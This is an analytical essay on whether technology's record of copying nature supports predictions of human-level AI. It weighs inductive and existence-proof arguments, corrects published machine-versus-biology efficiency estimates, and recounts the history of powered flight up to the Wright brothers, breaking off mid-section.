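# The record of predictions that technology would replicate nature, and whether the human mind is an exception

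## The argument from nature and what it claims

The argument from nature holds that engineers should be able to build human-level AI, a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people can. Its supporters point out that technology now does many things that only nature once did, and that nature has already produced a general intelligence in the human brain. Opponents answer that people have often promised to copy nature and failed, or that the mind differs from the earlier cases in some way that matters.

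The argument usually appears as a sentence or two in a longer discussion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, makes it in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a set of imagined arguments with forecasters. He writes of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI, that "the problem must be solvable in principle because human brains solve it". This claims only that a solution is possible. Yudkowsky says it isn't logically necessary that anyone will find one, but he would bet that someone eventually will, because people keep trying and keep making slow progress.

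Other writers base that further step on the whole history of technology. The brain and this history are different kinds of evidence, and an argument from one can fail even if an argument from the other succeeds.

### The inductive form

Induction is reasoning from cases already observed to a new one. Set out as premises, the inductive form runs:

1. Flight, light, the synthesis of organic chemicals and many other capabilities once belonged to nature alone.
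2. Technology later achieved each of them.
3. Nothing in nature has proved impossible to replicate.
4. The human mind is a natural capability, and it resembles the earlier ones in whatever made them replicable.
5. Therefore technology will replicate the mind.

The first two premises depend on who draws up the list. Successes come to mind more easily than things nobody has managed to copy, because we see the resulting products all around us. A list compiled from memory will therefore look better than the full record, which is a selection effect.

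Most of the disagreement is over premise 4, and people argued over similar premises well before AI research began. In the 1930s P. E. Cleator, founder of the British Interplanetary Society, wrote a book on rockets that urged readers to remember how impossible heavier-than-air flight had once seemed. The reviewer for *Nature* replied in 1936 that such an analogy "may be misleading" and dismissed the scheme as impracticable. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke reprints the review in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) as an example of expert folly. The reviewer was wrong about rockets but right about the analogy, since an inventor with a perpetual-motion machine can make the same appeal to the history of flight. Cleator had a better case because rocket theory supported him. As Clarke notes, Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and Oberth had worked out the fundamental equations years earlier. The precedent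 of flight gave readers little more than a reason to read those equations before dismissing the idea.

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is only probable, and it comes without a date, a price or a design.

### The existence-proof form

An existence proof, in this debate, is a working natural example. It shows that physical law allows a thing. The argument that starts from one goes as follows:

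1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. The brain produces human-level intelligence.
3. Therefore physical law allows human-level intelligence.
4. Whatever physical law allows, people can build, given enough knowledge and effort.
5. Therefore people can build human-level AI.

The argument from nature needs only one example, so nobody has to compile a fair list of cases. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calls the brain the only existence proof of general intelligence that we know of, perhaps in the universe, in the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026).

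Anyone who thinks the brain produces the mind will find steps 1 to 3 hard to reject. Step 4 is easier to doubt, because a thing's existence shows that some process made it, but not that humans can find and carry out such a process. Clarke asserts, without argument, that anything theoretically possible will be achieved in practice "if it is desired greatly enough".

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch gives a reason in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012). He appeals to the universality of computation, which he takes to be a property of the laws of physics. On this principle, a program on a general-purpose computer can emulate everything those laws require physical objects to do, in as fine detail as one likes, given enough time and memory. The brain is a physical object, so some program does what the brain does. If Deutsch is right, this closes part of the gap, because it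 moves the possibility from brains to computers, which people already know how to make. But the argument sets no limit on how much time or memory the program might need, and a program can exist in the mathematical sense without anyone ever writing it. Deutsch accepts the second point. In his view, nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, would have been. Yet at a Cambridge discussion summarised by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he called AGI inevitable as well as very hard, which assumes that people will keep trying until they succeed.

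Hassabis conjectures that most natural systems have a structure that a neural network running on an ordinary computer could learn, and he cites his company's success in predicting the shapes of proteins. A system that learns this structure can skip most of an impossibly large search, so the conjecture goes further than Deutsch's principle by addressing what computers can do in a reasonable time. But he expects some problems to stay out of practical reach for ordinary computers.

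In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) replaces the sweeping fourth premise with a narrower one. He argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. Before long, by which he means within centuries, we will be able to emulate this machine by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. If we emulate it, there will be AI. So, barring certain obstacles, there will be AI before long. An opponent can object that the brain is more than a machine, that we will never be able to emulate it, or that an emulation would not be intelligent.

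Chalmers supports his second premise partly by claiming that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes. He also uses the inductive form, appealing to the general progress of science, which keeps improving our understanding of biological machines and has met no apparent limit. The two forms are distinct in principle, but the existence proof alone is not enough to get from "physics allows it" to "we will do it", and the additional support usually comes from the record of past technology.

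### What would count as replicating the mind

Whether technology has "replicated" something in nature depends on what the word means. Functional replication means doing what a natural system does, by whatever method, as an airliner does when it flies without flapping its wings. Mechanism replication means doing it the way nature does, as a flapping aircraft or a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain would.

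The difference matters because a single existence proof shows only that one mechanism works. Yudkowsky has an invented critic, Humbali, raise this worry by suggesting that, for all anyone knows, the only way to get general intelligence into a computer is to simulate the brain neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter. Yudkowsky finds it far-fetched that every one of those chemical flows is useful for intelligence and that no simpler design is available. He is probably right, but his reason comes from what he knows about biology and computing, not from the mere fact that brains exist. Chalmers's version avoids the worry because it starts from emulation, which replicates the mechanism, and reaches a conclusion about function. For the purposes of the argument, he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour and sets consciousness aside.

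A human-level AI could do the work of a chemist, a lawyer and a novelist about as well as they do, and could take up other intellectual work as they might. A program that only plays chess would not qualify, however well it plays. Beyond this general idea, authors set different standards. Chalmers asks for a system at least as intelligent as an average human. Hassabis asks for all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and one test he proposes is whether a system trained on nothing later than 1910 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Very few people would pass that test. Deutsch excludes any program that lacks even one cognitive ability characteristic of people, and the ability he cares about most is creating new explanations. A machine could meet Chalmers's standard years before it met the other two, so two people can agree about every fact and still disagree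 about whether the argument's prediction has come true.

A demonstration is the first time someone shows that something works at all, and practical use begins when it is reliable and cheap enough for people to use routinely. For example, a chemist might demonstrate that a plant dye can be synthesized by making a few grams in a flask, but the синthetic dye reaches practical use only when a factory can sell it for less than growers charge. A long time can pass between the two, and forecasters often don't say which they mean.

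The claim that machines will one day think is a possibility claim, which becomes a date claim if we add "by 2001". Clarke made both kinds in a Caltech magazine article of about 1970. He wrote that ultra-intelligent machines were certain to come but that nobody knew when, and then that they would probably come by 2001. The date proved wrong, but that does not refute the claim that such machines will come. Clarke also erred in the other direction. A novel he wrote in 1947 put the first Moon landing in 1978, nine years too late. He recalls this in the introduction to the 1999 edition of *Profiles of the Future*, reproduced in *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025), where he also says that his only concern is "with what, not with when".

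The book also contains many open cases, capabilities that technology has not yet replicated and that count neither as successes nor as proofs of impossibility. Human immortality is one. Clarke lists it among ideas that people have had for centuries, along with flying machines, submarines, artificial life, levitation and telepathy. He remarks that some of these have arrived, some will, and some may be impossible, and asks, "But which?" The argument from nature offers a partial answer. Living things are an existence proof for artificial life, but telepathy has no such proof because no one has shown that telepaths exist.

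### Why "not yet" is always available

No evidence could refute premise 3 of the inductive form, that nothing in nature has proved impossible to replicate, even though it sounds like a finding from experience. Repeated failure could not refute it, because a supporter can always answer "not yet", and nobody can show that the next attempt will fail too. Only a physical law could rule something out, as the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion. But everything that happens in nature already obeys physical law, so no law can forbid what living brains do every day.

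The argument from nature is nearly unfalsifiable, though a physical law may still rule out a particular method on a human scale. The Sun holds its fuel together by its own gravity, which takes the mass of a star, so no power station will ever work that way. Even then, a supporter can fall back on the claim that some other method will perform the same function.

A claim of this kind carries very little information. Even if people never succeeded in half of today's open cases, it would always be true that nothing in nature had *proved* impossible. The inductive form of the argument is just as strong without premise 3. It then rests on the list of successes, and the strength of that list depends on how many cases remain open and how long people have worked on them.

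Clarke's condition that people must want a thing "greatly enough" protects his claim in the same way, since any failure can count as a failure of desire. When Chalmers presented his argument in a talk, he attached the words "absent defeaters" to every premise. The philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) took the phrase to exclude anything that might get in the way, which would have made the conclusion close to empty. In the published paper, Chalmers guards against this by limiting defeaters to whatever stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. This is an improvement, but he concedes in a footnote that the line is blurry between circumstances that block a capacity and circumstances that mean it was never there, and that a shortage of resources could fall on either side. He says this will not matter much for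 his purposes, but it matters a great deal for testing a possibility claim, because "we could build it if we had the resources" and "we cannot build it" may describe the same situation.

The simplest way to make a prediction that technology will replicate nature falsifiable is to add a deadline, such as "within fifty years." If the deadline is missed, however, this only disproves the claim about the date, and people can still claim that the replication is possible.

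### Failed promises and failed denials

Confident forecasts about technology go wrong in two ways. A failed promise is a forecast of success that did not come true in time, like Clarke's forecast of thinking machines by 2001, and a failed denial is a claim that something was impossible, which somebody later disproved by doing it.

Clarke's two categories of error both involve wrongly claiming that something is impossible. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see, or will not accept, where they lead. Clarke's examples include A. W. Bickerton, a professor who argued in 1926 that no projectile could reach the Moon because nitroglycerine holds only a tenth of the energy needed to lift its own weight clear of the Earth. Bickerton overlooked that a rocket can burn its fuel near the ground and send up a much lighter payload. In a failure of imagination, the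 forecaster reasons correctly from the available facts, but vital facts are still undiscovered and he does not allow that they might exist. The philosopher Auguste Comte declared in 1835 that we could never know the chemical make-up of the stars. The spectroscope, which identifies elements by their light, proved him wrong, but Clarke does not blame him for failing to foresee it.

Someone accused of a failure of nerve over human-level AI can fairly ask to see the facts that already point to success. That request doesn't answer an accusation of a failure of imagination, which claims that the decisive discovery is still to come. The same claim can be made in defence of any project, including a hopeless one.

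Clarke has no comparable category for failed promises. He says only that too much imagination is much rarer than too little, and mentions people such as Charles Babbage, whose design for a computing machine was too advanced for the precision engineering of his day. His best-known rule is similarly unbalanced: a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says that it is impossible. This imbalance may partly reflect how scientists think, but it also follows partly from logic. A single success refutes a claim that something is impossible, while no number of failures refutes a claim that it is possible, so a collection of experts' blunders about what can be done will consist almost entirely of denials. Denials that have held up, such as those aimed at perpetual motion, are seldom included because they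 are less interesting to read about. Clarke's examples are good evidence that eminent people can be badly wrong when they call something impossible, but they don't show how often this happens.

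## How machines compare with their natural models

Whether a machine has matched its natural counterpart depends on what we measure. Solar panels turn roughly ten times as large a share of sunlight into usable energy as leaves do. But the fastest-growing water plants recover the energy used to grow them in about half a day, while a solar panel takes roughly eleven years to recover the energy used to make it. These estimates come from Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher who compared engineered and evolved solutions to the same problems.

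### Christiano's comparison

Christiano compared how much energy or mass a machine and its natural counterpart need to reach the same performance. He gave the gaps in orders of magnitude, so a gap of three means a thousandfold difference.

| Machine | Measure | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy used | 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy used | 1–2 worse |
| Solar panel | Share of sunlight converted | 1 better |
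| Solar panel | Time to repay its energy cost | 4 worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Time to repay its energy cost | 2 worse |
| V100 chip | Computation per watt | 1–2 worse |
| V100 chip | Energy cost of manufacture | 4 worse |
| Photodetector | Overall performance for its power | 3–4 worse |
| Locomotion | Energy used | 2 worse |

He concludes that machines are typically two to three orders of magnitude less efficient than their biological counterparts, and that manufacturing costs differ by a further two to four. The gap was smaller and more consistent than he had expected.

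Christiano's method for estimating the energy used in manufacture is rough. For living tissue, he counts the food energy in its fat and protein and suggests adding 15–30% for making those building blocks. For a machine, he converts the price into energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour. A $15,000 dialysis machine that serves 15 patients costs $1,000 per patient, which converts to 20,000 kWh, compared with about 0.2 kWh for a kidney. But a machine's price also covers wages, patents and profit, which a body doesn't require. Christiano accepts that his conversion may favor evolution by up to an order of magnitude, and he reduces his estimate of the gap between dialysis machines and kidneys from five orders of magnitude to about four.

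Some rows of the table don't match his calculations. For energy storage, he estimates that a plant making liquefied methane must run for about 20,000 hours to store as much energy as was used to build it, while a liver needs about 12 hours. That is a gap of three orders of magnitude, but his table lists two. For the V100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, he calculates a manufacturing gap of about five orders of magnitude but enters four. He gives no calculation for locomotion, only notes on drones and robot arms.

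The photodetector row combines several measures into one score. Christiano's example is a 2003 camera sensor that uses about ten times as much power as the human eye, with a tenth of its resolution in time and a hundredth of its precision. Multiplying these factors puts the camera four orders of magnitude behind. However, the eye's figures are its best results on separate tests. Its sharpness, for instance, applies only to the centre of the visual field, and its speed was measured with coarse patterns. An eye probably can't achieve all of these results at once, so Christiano lowers his best guess to about three orders of magnitude.

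Robots' motors outperform animal muscle, but the robots themselves use more energy to move. According to *Minimally Actuated Walking*, legged robots such as Honda's Asimo have motors at least three to five times more efficient than mammalian muscle, yet they can use well over ten times as much energy as a person to walk. Hobby motors can deliver about 700 watts per kilogram, against roughly 200 for muscle, but the robotic rats surveyed in *Ethorobotic rats for rodent behavioral research* use 13.4 watts on average, while a real rat running as hard as it can puts out about 7. The robotic rats are also slower.

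### Checking the kidney

By Christiano's estimates, a dialysis machine uses 340 times as much energy as the kidneys, or about two and a half orders of magnitude more. The machine draws two to three kilowatts for ten hours a week, which he averages to 170 watts over the whole week. His figure for the kidneys is a guess that we can check. He didn't know how much energy they use, so he estimated it from their weight. The body uses about 80 watts and the kidneys make up about 0.5% of its mass, so he assigned them half a watt.

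Kidneys use far more energy than their weight suggests. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2010), in *Specific metabolic rates of major organs and tissues across adulthood*, tested a standard set of metabolic rates for each organ by using them to predict the resting energy use of 131 healthy adults. The predictions were close to the measured values, though about 3% too high for people over fifty. The standard rate for kidneys is 440 kilocalories per kilogram per day, and the average pair in the study weighed 0.29 kg, which gives 128 kilocalories a day, or 6.2 watts. This is twelve times Christiano's guess.

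The dialysis machine's 170 watts is therefore about 27 times what the kidneys use, which shrinks the gap from two and a half orders of magnitude to about one and a half. *Metabolic Chaos in Kidney Disease* supports this correction with a second estimate, that the kidneys account for around 10% of the body's oxygen consumption, which would be about 8 of Christiano's 80 watts. The kidneys use most of this energy to recover salt. *Renal Oxygenation in the Pathophysiology of Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that they filter about 180 litres of fluid a day and reabsorb nearly 99% of the sodium in it.

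Christiano's figure for the machine is better supported. Kotanko, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Allo-Hemodialysis*, give 7–16 kWh of electricity for a four-hour session, or 125–290 watts averaged over a week with three sessions. Australian researchers cited in *Green nephrology and eco-dialysis* measured 6.2 kWh per session for a machine with its own water treatment, and 12.0–19.6 kWh in clinics with a central system. By these figures, dialysis uses roughly 20 to 60 times as much energy as a pair of kidneys.

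The kidney still does more work than the dialysis machine in this comparison. A kidney recovers valuable substances from the fluid it filters, whereas dialysis removes small molecules indiscriminately and runs for only a fraction of the week, according to *Depletion of Uric Acid by Continuous Kidney Replacement Therapy*. Kidneys also help regulate hormones, blood pressure and the production of red blood cells. A machine that did all of this would probably need more power, so 20 to 60 is likely an underestimate for the kidney's full job.

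The artificial heart also compares better with the natural one when measured metabolic rates are used. Christiano assumes that a natural heart uses 2.5 watts and an artificial one much less than 50. The metabolic rates that Wang and colleagues tested imply about 6.6 watts for a natural heart, so the artificial one uses less than ten times as much power. It compares less well by weight, since the external pump in Christiano's example weighs 6 kg and a natural heart weighs 0.3 kg.

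### Flight and the solar aeroplane

AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, compared two flying animals with ten flying machines. It used two measures. One is the distance travelled per unit of energy. The other multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass, so that a heavy aircraft gets credit for everything it carries, including itself. These are the group's central estimates for seven of the twelve:

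| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model plane | 0.12 | 32 |
| Gossamer Albatross, pedalled by its pilot | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

AI Impacts concludes that flying machines are more efficient than flying animals on the measure that includes mass. That conclusion depends on the Zephyr, an unmanned solar aeroplane that the group added in 2022. Without it, the albatross would be more than three times as efficient as the best remaining machine, the 747.

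Basic physics shows that the Zephyr's figure can't be right. An aircraft in steady, level flight has to overcome drag, and its drag equals its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. This ratio is also the number of metres the aircraft can glide for each metre of height it loses. If no energy is wasted, then:

mass × distance ÷ energy = lift-to-drag ratio ÷ g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². Multiplying the AI Impacts score by g therefore gives the lowest lift-to-drag ratio that the aircraft could have. UBC's *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying*, from the University of British Columbia, uses the same reasoning with a ratio of 20 for an airliner.

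The 747's efficiency score is roughly consistent with its textbook lift-to-drag ratio of 20. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400* derives the score, 0.61, from the plane's fuel consumption and a range of possible weights. Multiplying it by gravitational acceleration, 9.8, gives 6. But only about a third of the energy in the fuel becomes useful work, according to UBC's *Air Transport*, so the plane's real lift-to-drag ratio should be about 18.

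For the Zephyr, the same multiplication gives almost 1,100. The best gliders manage about 70, and no aircraft comes anywhere near 1,000.

AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) undercounts the energy the plane used. It divides a flight of 56,000 km by the energy in a single full charge of the plane's batteries, 24 kg of cells holding 435 watt-hours per kilogram. But the Zephyr runs entirely on solar power and recharges its batteries so that it can fly through the night, as Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun* describes. The calculation therefore covers weeks of flying but counts only about one night's energy. AI Impacts mentions that it left out energy gained from sunlight and air currents, but it still ranks the Zephyr first.

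AI Impacts says the flight lasted 26 days, but the US Army statement it quotes gives 1,500 flight hours, or about 62 days, and mentions 26 days only as the previous record. A rough correction, assuming the plane used one full charge a day, lowers its score from 111.7 to about 1.8. This still leaves out the solar power that drives the propellers directly during the day. If the plane uses as much energy by day as by night, the score falls to about 0.9.

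The albatross also gets energy that is not included in the comparison. Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, divided the bird's average ground speed of 12 metres per second by the roughly 50 watts its body uses in flight. Multiplied by g, the resulting score implies a lift-to-drag ratio of 22 even if the bird's muscles wasted no energy. If they turn a fifth of their energy into work, Christiano's figure for a human arm, the ratio would have to exceed 100. Albatrosses make up the difference by drawing energy from the wind, probably with help from ocean swells, according to a 2026 study described in ACAP's *albatrosses in flight use wind and waves differently in two hemispheres*.

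Good aircraft and good animal flyers seem to use broadly similar amounts of energy to move a kilogram through the air, so there is little support for the claim that engineers beat evolution on this measure. The 747 is about three times as efficient as the monarch butterfly and less than a third as efficient as the albatross, but both animals get help from moving air. The measure also does not account for speed, and the 747 flies about twenty times as fast as the albatross.

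If weight is ignored, flying animals travel much farther than flying machines on the same amount of energy. AI Impacts estimates that a monarch butterfly can fly 100,000–600,000 metres on a kilojoule, about 200 times as far as the best machine. Correcting the figure for the Zephyr makes the model plane the best machine, at 32 metres, and raises the animals' advantage to about 11,000 times. Most of this advantage comes from size, since a monarch weighs about half a gram and a 747 weighs hundreds of millions of times more. The measure is therefore almost useless to an airline, though it might help someone designing a tiny drone.

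### Chips and brains

Christiano estimates that a V100 chip performs about 50 teraflops, or 50 trillion arithmetic operations per second, on 300 watts, and that the brain performs 1,000 teraflops on 20 watts, which makes the brain 300 times as efficient. He then reduces the gap to one or two orders of magnitude for three reasons: the V100 moves more data per operation than the brain seems to, it works at a higher numerical precision than the brain probably needs, and 1,000 teraflops is at the high end of his range for the brain.

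Newer chips have narrowed the gap. Nvidia's B200, which went into data centres in large numbers in 2025, has a rated peak of about 2,250 teraflops at the V100's 16-bit precision and draws up to 1,000 watts. By Christiano's figures, the brain is about 22 times as efficient as a B200 running at that peak. But his figure of 50 teraflops for the V100 was about 40% of that chip's rated peak. If the B200 also reaches 40% of its peak in use, the brain is about 55 times as efficient. At equal precision, then, chips have become five or six times more efficient since the V100 came out in 2017, whereas Christiano had estimated a tenfold gain every five years. Using lower precision increases the gain, because the B200 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers.

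The figure for the brain is much less certain than the one for the chip. Neurons don't perform floating-point arithmetic, so any such figure is an estimate of how much computing a machine would need to do what the brain does. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used what is known about neurons and synapses to estimate a range of 10 to 100,000 teraflops. He thought it more likely than not that 1,000 would be enough, given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. At the top of his range, the brain is more than 2,000 times as efficient as a B200 running at its peak, while at the bottom, the chip is four or five times as efficient as the brain.

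We don't know whether the brain or the chip is ahead, because we don't know how many operations the brain's work requires, and we won't learn that by building a better chip. The brain's power consumption is less uncertain. The rates that Wang and colleagues tested put it at about 15 watts, close to the usual figure of 20.

### Is the gap constant?

The supposed consistency of these gaps matters for forecasting AI. If machines usually trail their natural counterparts by about the same factor, a forecaster can adjust the size of the brain by that factor to estimate how large an artificial neural network must be to match it. Forecasts based on biological anchors, the kind Yudkowsky criticizes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, need some such adjustment.

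A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a post criticising Open Philanthropy's AI forecasts, objects that there is no obvious reason for the gap between machines and their natural models to be the same in different fields. Kidneys, eyes and brains work in completely different ways, and the evidence that machines trail them all by a similar factor comes from Christiano's eight-page document. The commenter would take the idea more seriously if somebody chose the measures in advance, added more cases and checked whether the gaps were also similar in 1950 or 2000. It would also help to know why a forecaster should compare the size of a brain with the size of a neural network, rather than the computation each needs to learn.

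The commenter suggests a possible explanation. Evolution and human engineers both search through a huge number of designs. If both are still far from the best possible design, the gap between them might depend mainly on how much of the search each has completed. That could produce similar gaps in unrelated fields, but only where much improvement is still possible. In flight, drag and gravity limit both animals and aircraft, and the gap largely disappears.

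Christiano's own historical estimates are evidence against a constant gap. He estimates that computing became about three orders of magnitude more efficient between 2000 and the V100. If the V100 trailed the brain by one or two orders of magnitude, chips in 2000 trailed it by four or five. Cameras had improved by only one or two orders of magnitude since the early 1990s. Gaps that close at such different speeds can't stay equal for long, so any similarity when he wrote may have been a coincidence.

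More cases would help settle this, but few people have collected them. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists 32 problems that the group might study, from jumping to adhesiveness, but reports no results yet. Christiano also wanted a more representative sample, though he admitted it is hard to say what one would look like.

### Judging planes by the standards of birds

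Measures such as energy per kilogram at least matter to engineers. The writer Alexey Guzey mocked tests that don't matter to them in a 2022 satire, parts of which he generated with the language model GPT-3. His narrator is unimpressed by aeroplanes and concludes that "general flight" is still decades away and that the jobs of carrier pigeons are safe. He argues that no plane has ever caught a goat, thrown it off a cliff and eaten it, and that planes can't push a rival's eggs out of a nest as a cuckoo chick does or hold steady in a storm like a hummingbird.

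The joke is aimed at people who dismiss AI by listing human abilities it still lacks. Aircraft transformed travel and war without matching most of the abilities of birds. One reader pointed out that engineers could build a machine that drags goats off cliffs and digests them for fuel, but nobody has a reason to. Many differences between machines and animals exist because nobody wants to remove them, so they aren't evidence of what engineers can or can't build.

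The analogy is weaker for claims about human-level AI, because the term partly means having a broad range of abilities. An airline doesn't need its planes to hunt as birds do, but a company that wants one system to do any office job will care if a system that writes good reports can't notice its own mistakes. Whether a missing ability matters depends on whether the work requires it.

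## How powered flight was achieved, and what it shows

The argument from nature relies on the aeroplane more than on any other case. On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, Wilbur and Orville Wright made four flights in a powered machine, the longest lasting 59 seconds. People had been trying to fly for thousands of years, and several eminent men had recently written that nobody would succeed soon, or at all.

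Octave Chanute was an American engineer who corresponded with the Wrights. In *Experiments in Flying* (about 1900), written before their first powered flight, he said that flight had never seemed to him as hopeless as perpetual motion, because "Birds gave daily proof that flying could be done". But he thought somebody would first have to build a light enough motor. In 1874 he put his notes away because the subject was interfering with his work. When he returned to them fourteen years later, motors had come close to birds in power for their weight, and he expected stability in the air to be the next obstacle.

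### Attempts before the Wrights

Many early inventors tried to copy the bird's flapping wings, which both hold it up and drive it forward. Leonardo da Vinci and many after him designed machines in which a man would flap wings with his own muscles. Around 1800 the English baronet George Cayley found a better approach. He separated lift from thrust, using a fixed wing to hold the machine up and something else to push it forward. Engineers could then work on the wing by building gliders and leave the engine for later.

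Engines took a long time to become powerful enough for their weight. Henri Giffard's steam-powered airship of 1852 had a 3-horsepower engine that weighed 462 pounds, according to a review by Chanute reproduced on Today in Science History. That is about 11 watts per kilogram.

Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, relied on sheer power. His steam-driven aeroplane of 1894 weighed about three and a half tonnes, had more than 300 horsepower and ran on a railway track with guard rails to keep it from rising too far. It lifted hard enough to break the guard rails, and Maxim shut off the steam. He had shown that an engine could lift people off the ground, but he had no good way to balance the machine in the air.

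Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, started with unmanned models. On 6 May 1896 a steam-driven one weighing nearly 30 pounds flew over the Potomac River for about a minute and a half. Langley (1902), in *The Langley Aerodrome*, recalls that it took him nearly three years to get a satisfactory flight after he had a model with enough power to fly. He spent that time working on launching gear that could fail in the slightest breeze, wings that bent out of shape as soon as they took the load, and finally "the all-important difficulty of balancing".

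After this success, Langley wrote that he had proved mechanical flight practicable and that "the great universal highway overhead is now soon to be opened". The passage appears in Library of America's *From Into the Blue* (2013). "Soon" is hard to test, but regular passenger airlines were still about twenty years away. Langley then built a full-size machine with money from the US War Department. It crashed into the Potomac on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew.

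Chanute's forecast was more specific. He thought it "not at all improbable" that someone would fly about a mile with a motor "within a year or so". The Wrights first flew that far in 1904, about three years later than he forecast.

### What the doubters wrote

In a letter of 8 December 1896, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". Popular histories often credit him instead with saying that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow* (Pritchard, 1956) prints the whole letter, in which Kelvin turns down Baden-Powell's invitation to join Britain's Aeronautical Society. He expected no good results from any of the trials he had heard of, but he gave no reasons. In a 1902 newspaper interview he went further and said that no aeroplane would ever be practically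 successful, a prediction that clearly failed. In 1897 Baden-Powell, whose society then had 39 members, forecast that aerial navigation would very probably play a prominent part in the next great war.

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the astronomer Simon Newcomb declined to answer yes or no. He accepted that a model with a bird's weight and movements would fly like a bird, but he thought a machine able to carry a man wherever he liked would require "some new metal or some new force".

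Newcomb's main argument was geometrical. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the load. Small machines therefore have the advantage, and Newcomb predicted that a watchmaker would make the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

The geometry is correct, but designers can get around it. Lift increases with the square of speed, so a wing can carry twice the load by moving about 40% faster. Designers can also change the structure with size. Newcomb imagined wings made from a rigid metal sheet of 400 square metres, while the Wrights used about 47 square metres of cloth on a light wooden frame. He also overlooked public evidence, which in Clarke's terms was a failure of nerve. Langley's steam model, about as heavy as a condor, had flown five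 years earlier.

Newcomb returned to the subject in the *Independent* in October 1903. He repeated the argument about size, according to the newspaper summary *The Prospects for Flying*, and added a problem about landing. In the passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he pointed out that an aeroplane stays up only because it is moving, and asked how the pilot could ever stop. He doubted that any inventor had described a solution even on paper, but Chanute had published one about three years before. Chanute's glider pilots copied the sparrow, which throws its body back just before it lands and tilts its wings up to brake against the air. They made about a thousand glides without a sprained ankle.

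Newcomb's best-known statement is that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could produce a practicable flying machine. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes a narrower version, about a machine "by which men can fly long distances". The 260-metre flight at Kitty Hawk was too short to refute this version, but Harry Atwood's flight from St Louis to New York in 1911 refuted it.

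He also objected to an early version of the inductive argument. He wrote that it was unsound to reason that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" about something that people had long sought and never found. He compared flight to squaring the circle, which mathematicians had attempted for thousands of years before they proved that it couldn't be done. He was right that the inference was unsound, but his comparison was poor because flight, unlike squaring the circle, already had a natural example in birds.

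The most famous failed denial is *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, a *New York Times* editorial published on 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's first crash. Its writer supposed that evolution might need a thousand years to get a bird with rudimentary wings to fly, or ten thousand if the bird had no wings. The writer thought engineers might need one to ten million years, because they work with passive matter, which can't help by trying to fly, and then only if they could overcome the limits on how strong a light material can be. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial appeared. The editorial is a satire and the numbers are partly a joke, but its writer seems serious in thinking that engineers could not do quickly what had taken evolution so long.

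### How the Wrights did it

Early glider pilots died because they could not keep their craft balanced. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal made more than 2,000 glides starting in 1891, steadying himself by shifting his weight under fixed wings, and died in a crash in August 1896. The English engineer Percy Pilcher, who balanced the same way, died in 1899. Chanute wanted a machine that would balance itself, so he mounted the wings of one glider on pivots and springs that let them move with the gusts. Langley also aimed for automatic balance, because he suspected that even an intelligent steersman on board could hardly react fast enough.

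The Wrights left the balancing to the pilot and gave him control over all three axes of rotation. An elevator at the front raised or lowered the nose. Wires twisted the wings so that one side lifted more than the other, which rolled the machine. A rudder kept the nose from swinging the wrong way during the roll. The machine was unstable, much as a bicycle is, but a practised pilot could fly it. The brothers practised on gliders, making more than 700 glides in 1902, before they built a powered machine.

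The Wright brothers also had to correct the published data on wings. Their glider of 1901 produced much less lift than the standard tables predicted, so that autumn they built a small wind tunnel, a wooden box with a fan at one end, and measured the lift and drag of up to 200 model wings. They found that a figure for air pressure that engineers had used since the eighteenth century was about 50% too high. They used their measurements to design longer, narrower wings, and then designed propellers by treating each blade as a wing that moves in a circle. Finally, their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built the engine in their bicycle workshop, and it first ran in February 1903.

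### The power needed for level flight

In level flight, an aircraft needs power equal to its drag times its speed through the air. With the earlier formula for drag, that gives:

power = weight × speed ÷ lift-to-drag ratio

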